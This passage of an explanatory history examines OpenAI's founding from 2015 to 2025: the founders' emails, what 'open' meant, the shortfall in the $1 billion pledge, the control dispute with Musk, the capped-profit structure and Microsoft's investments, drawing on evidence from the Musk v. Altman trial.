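Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups money and advice in exchange for shares. In early 2015 he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Much like Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he recommended, he argued that a machine might wipe people out through indifference, as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without wishing them harm. Altman did not know whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away, but he thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". In a second post he called on governments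 to regulate the development of such machines.

Altman gave no probability, and he risked little by writing the posts, but he wrote them before he had an AI lab to promote. He was warning about a machine that nobody controls, but the plan he sent Musk a few months later dealt mostly with the danger that the wrong company would control it.

### From a "Manhattan Project" to a nonprofit

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world, while the staff would get start-up-like pay if the project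 worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring, quoted the email to show what had worried the founders.

Even if nobody can stop AI, people who worry about it need not build it themselves. They could fund safety research, as Musk had done in January, or press for regulation, as Altman was doing. Altman's case for building AI also depended on the premise that it matters a great deal who builds it first. His only argument for this in the email is the remark about Google.

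On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, which is now a trial exhibit (Field, 2026, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*). The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would receive Y Combinator shares, whose value did not depend on what they built, so they would have less financial reason to rush out something dangerous.

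Musk answered, "Agree on all." If Mallaby's dating is right, he attended the meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX about two months later.

Altman wanted to spread the power of AI among individuals, but his plan left the hard questions to five rich men, including himself. In October he suggested a safety board that would start even smaller, with only him and Musk, and might add three others over the following year. The board would be a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, presumably by analogy with the two keys used to launch a nuclear missile. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

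By 20 November Altman had moved this power to the ordinary board of directors. He now planned a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, run by himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher they were recruiting from Google. Two outsiders would join them later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The rule would have constrained the researchers but hardly the directors, who would have both run the lab and decided whether to approve such releases.

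The rule may not have survived even in that form. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the lab filed with California's attorney general, have headings for committees, grants and insurance but none for dangerous technology. They also made the directors the corporation's only members and let only members vote on changes to the bylaws. The directors could therefore have removed such a rule at any time, whereas DeepMind's founders had put their ethics board into a contract with another party.

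Musk's reply to Altman did not comment on the safety rule. He objected that the lab sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock would confuse the researchers' incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote, meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. Within days he had come to favor an independent charity, apparently after a call on 22 November with Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. The charity would try to earn more than it spent and put any surplus into its reserves.

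Musk wanted to call OpenAI "Freemind", to suggest digital intelligence that would be free for all, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief", even if this left him less time for SpaceX and Tesla. He had given the same warning publicly at MIT a year earlier. Since he had little to gain by repeating it in private to Altman, who already agreed with him, this is some of the best evidence that Musk meant his warnings.

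### Musk's account of his quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI's origin to a conversation with Google's Larry Page, which Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates to 2015. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk said he had learned that Page lacked concern about AI safety. He said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. According to Musk, Page then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk said this was the reason OpenAI exists, and described the opposite of Google as "an open-source nonprofit", according to *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News.

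Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called Musk's story "oft-told". This time he told it as a plaintiff trying to convince a jury that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". Musk acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

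Musk's quarrel with Page may well have happened much as Musk describes it, and it could explain why he joined and why he cared so much. But it does not explain why Altman had the idea for the lab, and it is a weak explanation of OpenAI's nonprofit form. When Altman proposed the lab, his stated reason was that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first, and he did not mention Page's opinions. When Altman described a nonprofit in November, Musk's first reaction was to suggest a company.

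### Recruiting against Google and Facebook

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's founders thought that talent mattered most. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers were well worth getting but played "a less important role". If so, a charity could hope to compete, because it would need excellent researchers more than billions of dollars' worth of chips. The decision to start as a nonprofit therefore rested partly on a mistaken technical forecast. In a 2022 interview quoted in the open letter by Hedley and colleagues, Altman said that the founders "did not expect massive scale to be as important" as it proved to be.

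The founders wrote their launch announcement mainly for recruits. Musk sent Altman a draft of its opening on 8 December and told him that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman had said in November that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least those the lab wanted to hire. In his draft, Musk described a lab that would spread AI as widely as possible, "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power was not "overly concentrated". Altman's version kept this idea and added that a lab without financial obligations could focus on doing good. Neither draft mentioned extinction, or even safety. In the published opening, the only reference to safety is the word "safely", though a later sentence is about the damage AI might do to society.

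The founders appealed to recruits' idealism, although both co-chairs had made far more alarming statements in public. Brockman hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company, and he thought this was also the best way to make OpenAI a leading institution. The nonprofit form made the appeal believable. Fan (2015) wrote in *Inside OpenAI* that by giving up the need for financial gain, the lab could place itself on "sky-high moral grounds".

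Both drafts also included a warning that the pay would be low compared with what others would offer. The founders left this out of the published text and warned only that "the work is difficult". On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked whether he could raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the recruits cared most about the mission, but that a raise would be a good signal.

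Brockman's standard offer had been $175,000 a year plus a 0.25% interest in each batch of Y Combinator start-ups. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Brockman listed what rivals were paying. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, $800,000, much of it in stock. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

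Zaremba joined OpenAI anyway, which suggests that something other than pay attracted him. But the sacrifice was smaller for some of the others. DeepMind had offered "John", presumably John Schulman, $250,000 in total, which was less than OpenAI's new salary. OpenAI had no shares of its own to give, so it offered Y Combinator stock, and Musk added SpaceX stock as an option. Brockman reckoned that 0.12% of the Y Combinator stock was worth about $125,000, so a founding member's 0.25% would have been worth roughly $260,000, although nobody could sell it for eight years. Being a charity helped the founders appeal to people's consciences, but it made competitive pay harder to arrange.

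Musk told Brockman to offer more, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever answered that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

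In these emails Musk's fear of AI is hard to distinguish from his fear of Google, since the disaster he pictured was Google's lab, DeepMind, controlling the technology. Someone who mainly feared AI itself would want everybody to slow down, but Musk wanted to hurry, as someone who mainly feared Google would. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because its sense of urgency was not as high. For Musk, at least, the nonprofit seems to have been a way to beat Google, and he began to doubt it when Google stayed ahead.

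### What "open" meant

The founders used "open" to mean both publishing their research and sharing the benefits of AI, but in public they emphasized publishing. According to the launch announcement, the lab would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but that it would be open source and "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Higginbotham (2015) likewise wrote in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that the lab would make any advances publicly available.

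Three weeks before the launch, Altman had told Musk that the board would be able to block dangerous releases, so his statement to Levy was stronger than his private plan. The launch announcement was more careful. In *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wrote that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted those words the next day in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

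The copy now on the lab's website, OpenAI (2015), omits "safely" and has only "as possible". The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the sentence without "safely" on 17 December 2015, so the change may date from OpenAI's first week. Whatever the reason, the edit makes the original promise look less conditional than it was.

### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought that open AI research might be disastrous. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes an imaginary race between Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his machine for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr Good and give him a long lead. But if Dr Good publishes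 what he discovers, Dr Amoral can use it to switch on a machine while Dr Good is still testing.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. In a "hard takeoff", AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month. Many people would then have useful AIs of similar strength only briefly, so giving everyone access would not balance power. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, it also makes little difference who owns it. Alexander accepted that openness would do some good if progress was slow and control was easy, because it would stop one owner from gaining too much power. He did not think that benefit was worth a higher risk of extinction, since governments have ways of dealing with monopolists.

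Levy had already asked the founders whether a "Dr. Evil" could use their work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together hold the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would probably do the same, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. This is a reasonable answer about misuse, but it does not address the danger in Altman's own blog post, a machine that wipes people out because it is indifferent to them, since many such machines would not obviously be safer than one.

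The founders gave a better reply in private. On 2 January 2016 an unnamed acquaintance sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He proposed that the lab become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied five minutes later, "Yup." Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) published this exchange in response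 to Musk's lawsuit, where it helps OpenAI's case.

Sutskever's plan does not fully answer the objection. A hard takeoff would give little warning, so the lab might not realise how close it was until it had published too much. If it did stop publishing in time, a small group would hold the technology alone, which is what Musk accused DeepMind of wanting. The plan made sense only if people had more reason to trust this group than Google, and the main reason to do so was that OpenAI was a nonprofit.

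The founders disclosed part of the plan. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired magazine, saying that giving away research was best for now but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI wrote on an early "About" page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Neither statement gave recruitment as a reason for being open. A researcher who joined in December 2015 because of what Altman told Levy would not have known that the research director expected to share less later.

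### What the certificate of incorporation promised

OpenAI's founding legal document also contains a promise of openness. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, a copy of which it gave California in 2017, states that the lab's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It adds that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate does not mention AGI, humanity or safety. Coverage of the trial has obscured the promise of openness. Field describes one exhibit as the articles of incorporation of the same date and quotes their purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", but that wording is almost certainly later.

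Hedley and colleagues cite amended articles of 23 April 2020 for the sentence about AGI. Amended certificates normally repeat the date of the original filing, which may explain the mix-up. The later text is stronger in one respect, since it adds all of humanity and the safe development of AGI. But the version Field quotes replaces the original's "open source" with "distribute", and a company can distribute technology by selling access to it.

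The original wording fits Musk's description of an "open-source nonprofit" better than the later wording, although "seek to" and "when applicable" gave the directors a lot of discretion. The certificate was firmer that OpenAI was not to exist for anyone's private gain and that its property was irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, its remaining assets would go to another charity or to a government.

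In the registration form that California's attorney general received in August 2017, OpenAI still said it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". This description was compatible with Sutskever's email but included nothing about sharing less later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later changed the mission statement in its annual tax filings six times in nine filings, and had removed every reference to safety by the 2025 form.

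## What happened to OpenAI's $1 billion pledge?

Between 2016 and 2020 OpenAI received about $133 million in gifts, or 13% of the $1 billion it had announced at its launch. Part of that came from a grant-maker that had not joined the pledge. By early 2018 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost more than the full $1 billion, and had quarrelled over who should control a company that could raise that much. OpenAI had also lost Elon Musk, its largest donor. In March 2019 it announced a company whose first investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the new company.

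### How $100 million became $1 billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In an October 2015 email that Field describes, Altman suggested to Musk that they start with a commitment of that size and said he hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week". He expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI lab. Gates was not among the funders OpenAI named two months later.

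On 22 November, after reading a draft of the launch announcement, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI (2024) published these lines in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Musk chose the figure for how it would sound, and his email includes no budget or timeline for when the lab would need the money.

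OpenAI's announcement named nine funders: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys and YC Research, Y Combinator's research nonprofit. It did not say how much each would give or when. Journalists have since often attributed the whole sum to Musk. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), for example, OpenAI had said that Musk committed to giving as much as $1 billion. The journalists were closer to the truth than the announcement, because Musk had privately promised to make up any shortfall.

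The $1 billion figure was very effective publicity. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described the lab as having been "endowed with $1 billion" and explained that even this had not been enough. But an endowment is money that a charity already holds, and OpenAI did not have one.

### What arrived

OpenAI said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In its October 2025 motion asking the court to rule without a trial, OpenAI (2025) reported a total of $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020, based on its tax filings. By either count, the nonprofit received 13% to 14% of the $1 billion pledged.

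Musk contributed about $38 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave a partial breakdown in her January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020, and gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts. OpenAI's figure of "less than $45M" is consistent with this total. Musk also donated four Tesla cars, according to a document that Lopatto and Robertson (2026) described from the courtroom, but these would not change the total much.

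Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, 29% of the gifts it received up to 2020, but he has claimed to have given a lot more. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he had provided almost all of OpenAI's early funding, and in March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million. Under oath in April 2026 he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," and argued that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

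Musk's share of the donations had once been much larger. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes from November 2017, in which Musk complains that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and that other people named on the website had given nothing. By then he had paid roughly $28 million, including rent. If his percentage was right, OpenAI had received only about $40 million in cash in its first two years, and the other donors gave most of their $95 million after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts.

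Musk's cash all reached OpenAI through intermediaries, so legally none of it came directly from him. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that could accept tax-deductible gifts for OpenAI while the lab waited for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. In such a fund, a charity takes ownership of the money, and the donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend, but not order, where the money goes. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk therefore "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and had no right to sue over how it used them, but the judge let the case go to trial. This argument over legal standing does not change how much OpenAI received because of him.

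### Open Philanthropy's grant

One of the largest gifts came from Open Philanthropy, which was not among the nine funders who made the pledge. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. If it paid the full amount, the nine gave at most $103 million, or about 10% of what they had promised. In that case, Musk and Open Philanthropy, who both gave because they worried about advanced AI, accounted for just over half of all donations.

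OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. In return for the grant, Open Philanthropy received no shares but got a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. In 2011, Karnofsky had doubted that the Singularity Institute's team could do much about AI risk.

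*OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant. Its staff thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. They saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI (AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), state-of-the-art research, and top researchers. If such AI arrived within 20 years, they expected OpenAI to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. They had disagreed with the launch announcement's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be important, but later statements from OpenAI had reassured them.

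This applies the founders' argument to philanthropy: somebody will build AGI, so people who worry about it should be involved. It has the same weakness, because the board seat was useful only if a director could change what the lab did, while the money would help advance AI either way.

According to the disclosures at the end of the page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI as a leading lab "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", so at least two of those advisers worked for the organisation that was to receive the money. This overlap illustrates how small the circle of donors and researchers worried about AI still was. It does not show that the judgement was wrong, and OpenAI did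 become a leading lab.

Whether OpenAI needed the grant is less clear. A commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Altman's attitude was more "we'd love to have you" than a plea for money, and rejected the claim that Open Philanthropy had helped create OpenAI. The lab was indeed fifteen months old at the time of the grant. Still, the grant's $10 million a year was a lot for an organisation that had probably received about $40 million in cash by late 2017.

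### Microsoft's discount

In September 2016 Microsoft also offered OpenAI cloud computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. In exchange, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's software tools and "evangelize" them to other researchers. Musk told Altman that the terms made him nauseous. Within four days Microsoft had dropped the promotional duties and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time, and Musk accepted.

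At list prices, Microsoft's $50 million discount on computing was worth more than everything Musk ever gave, although the computing cost Microsoft less than those prices suggest. So within a year of OpenAI's launch, a big technology company was one of its most important supporters. Microsoft could provide computing for less than philanthropists would have had to pay for it.

### Why gifts were not enough

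By June 2017 Sutskever no longer thought that talent mattered more than computers. He wrote to Musk that in the past a big cluster let a lab run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university group could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of chips and run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before, and that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

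A month later, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips on which labs train AI models, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000. Buying the GPUs he wanted would cost up to $12 million, and running them would cost another $5 million to $6 million over the next year. Under the plan, OpenAI's staff would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020, and good researchers were expensive. Kahn found in the lab's tax filings that it had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Sutskever thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

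Donations could have covered the first year's hardware, since Musk alone was giving $20 million a year, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially. By November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need up to $150 million for 2018, more than all the donations it received in five years.

OpenAI has since argued that it needed more capital than donations could provide. That is very plausible for the $10 billion, but OpenAI leaves out the money its funders had already promised. The missing $867 million would have covered spending at Brockman's upper limit for nearly six years, or perhaps two or three if costs doubled annually. If the funders had paid the full pledge, the founders could have delayed looking for investors, though they probably couldn't have avoided it.

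OpenAI's founders disagreed about how much more they could raise from donors. According to Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with the lab, Brockman and Sutskever believed in September 2017 that they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He also told Zilis that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Karnofsky had not firmly committed to this. Musk was the most pessimistic, and predicted in November that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills".

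### The dispute over control

All four founders were willing to consider a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step. On 15 September he created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., and *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces its registration.

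The founders disagreed about who would control the company. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a table of shareholdings that gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, leaving just under 16% for employees. The split was their proposal, but earlier that month Brockman had described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning between 50% and 60%. Musk was the lab's biggest backer and thought his shareholding should reflect this, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

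Sutskever suggested a board on which Musk would have three seats and the other founders one each, so that Musk could block any decision but not force one through. Musk asked for four seats out of seven. He said that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members.

Musk's plan did not guarantee that he would give up control. It required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new board member, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority for as long as he liked. He told the jury that his shareholding would also have shrunk as investors joined. He may well have meant to give up control, but the other founders would have had to trust him to do it.

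Brockman and Sutskever had seen this problem in August, when they told Zilis that they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September, close to signing, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

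Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He had already stopped funding it several weeks before the email he called the final straw, while the talks were still going on. In late August Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, told him that he had held back the usual quarterly $5 million and asked whether to continue, and Musk said yes. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

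Brockman and Sutskever had both moral and financial reasons to reject a company under Musk's control, so it is hard to tell how much their fear of a dictatorship mattered. They risked losing their main donor by raising that fear, and they offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if Musk would give up absolute control. In the same email, however, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions. Brockman's private notes from that September list two objections to Musk's terms, the loss of "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

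Musk's fears are just as hard to separate from his interests. According to Brockman's notes of a call in September, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" that they "not lose moral high ground" as they moved away from a pure nonprofit. His remark shows that the founders knew how useful it was to look principled. In the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission should be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI, which is good evidence that the founders also used this language among themselves, when they had nobody to impress.

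### Tokens, Tesla and Musk's exit

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed to try to raise more money for the nonprofit. They also considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens, through which OpenAI hoped to raise $10 billion. The tokens seem to have been a way to buy computing power in advance. OpenAI says that Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018 and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. On 21 January Altman warned him that members of the safety team had many concerns about the sale. Ten days later Musk wrote that he would not support it because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility", and Brockman replied that the others had come to the same view.

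Musk preferred to bring the lab into Tesla. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI the previous June, wrote to him that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale. Karpathy added that publishing its research might even make things worse, since Google could copy every advance for free. He suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", with Tesla using revenue from self-driving cars to pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was exactly right, although he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google.

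Tesla could probably have raised the money, but the plan would have brought back both problems that OpenAI's founders had tried to avoid. Brockman and Sutskever had pointed out in September that Tesla had a duty to maximise returns for its shareholders, which did not match OpenAI's mission. The plan would also have put the lab under Musk, and they turned it down.

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI told the public that Tesla's growing work on AI gave him a conflict of interest. This was true, but he had already told his co-founders privately that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He also told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering without a dramatic change at 0%, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He still kept paying OpenAI's rent,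 which came to nearly $10 million after he left.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's solution was a company that offered investors large but capped returns, so that they would not own everything AGI might earn. In March 2018 Altman was considering a cap of 50 times an investor's money. When OpenAI announced the company in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) on 11 March 2019, the cap for the first round was 100 times. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation.

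OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran it as the general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the profits but did not run the business. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a cap on their returns, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected later investors to accept caps at lower multiples of their investment, because they would be taking less risk.

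The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that the lab had published in 2018. Investors and employees signed agreements that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where the mission might conflict with the partners' interests, including on any payout. These rules were much stronger than anything in the 2015 bylaws. But the directors still chose their own successors, so compliance depended on the directors themselves.

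In a large purple box at the top of the term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, OpenAI warned investors that they might lose all their money and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Further down, OpenAI reserved the right to spend all its income on research and never make a profit. The founders may have believed all of this, but the warning also protected the company from investors who might later complain. Unlike most donors, the investors were offered a possible return of a hundred times their money.

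Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round, with returns capped at $1 billion. The table shows how the investor and the nonprofit would divide the money earned by that stake, ignoring all other stakes for simplicity.

| What the stake earns | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 (loses $10 million) | $0 |
| $5 million | $5 million (loses half) | $0 |
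| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

The cap makes no difference in the first four cases. Even if an investment returns twenty times its cost, a great success by most standards, the nonprofit gets nothing from it. The nonprofit receives most of the money only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history. OpenAI's founders expected AGI to make the company that valuable, so they could believe they had saved most of AGI's value for humanity. An investor who thought AGI was a fantasy gave up nothing by agreeing to the cap. The design is therefore consistent with a sincere belief in AGI, but accepting it was not evidence of that belief, because the cap would not reduce anyone's returns for years.

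A witness for OpenAI testified that the partnership's total profit cap was "north of $250 billion". According to the ruling on FindLaw, the nonprofit would share in the profits only after the other partners had received that much. The nonprofit had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the company. The donors' $133 million had paid for much of the work behind that property.

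### Microsoft and the later rounds

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP, the same amount as the 2015 pledge. Altman had begun talking to Microsoft in March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left, about a business selling hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

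Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a significant but not majority stake and had not yet used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI refused to disclose Microsoft's cap. The court ruling later put it at $20 billion, or 20 times the investment. Microsoft was to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and become its only cloud provider, so some of the $1 billion would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

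Microsoft invested three more times before OpenAI removed the profit caps in its October 2025 restructuring. Other investors also bought stakes in these years, but the terms of Microsoft's deals best show what happened to the caps.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Limit on its return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion (20 times) |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion (6 times) |
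| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion (6 times), rising 20% a year from 2025 |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | Not given in the ruling |
| October 2025 | Earlier investments become a stake of about 27% | None |

The multiples fell, as OpenAI had said they would. But a cap that rises 20% a year doubles in about four years, and ten such increases would have raised $60 billion to roughly $370 billion, so by 2023 the cap was already becoming a weak promise. Microsoft's four investments total $13.75 billion, about a hundred times what all the donors gave between 2016 and 2020. In May 2026, when the judge dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to go public, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

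## Did OpenAI's founding commitments bind it?

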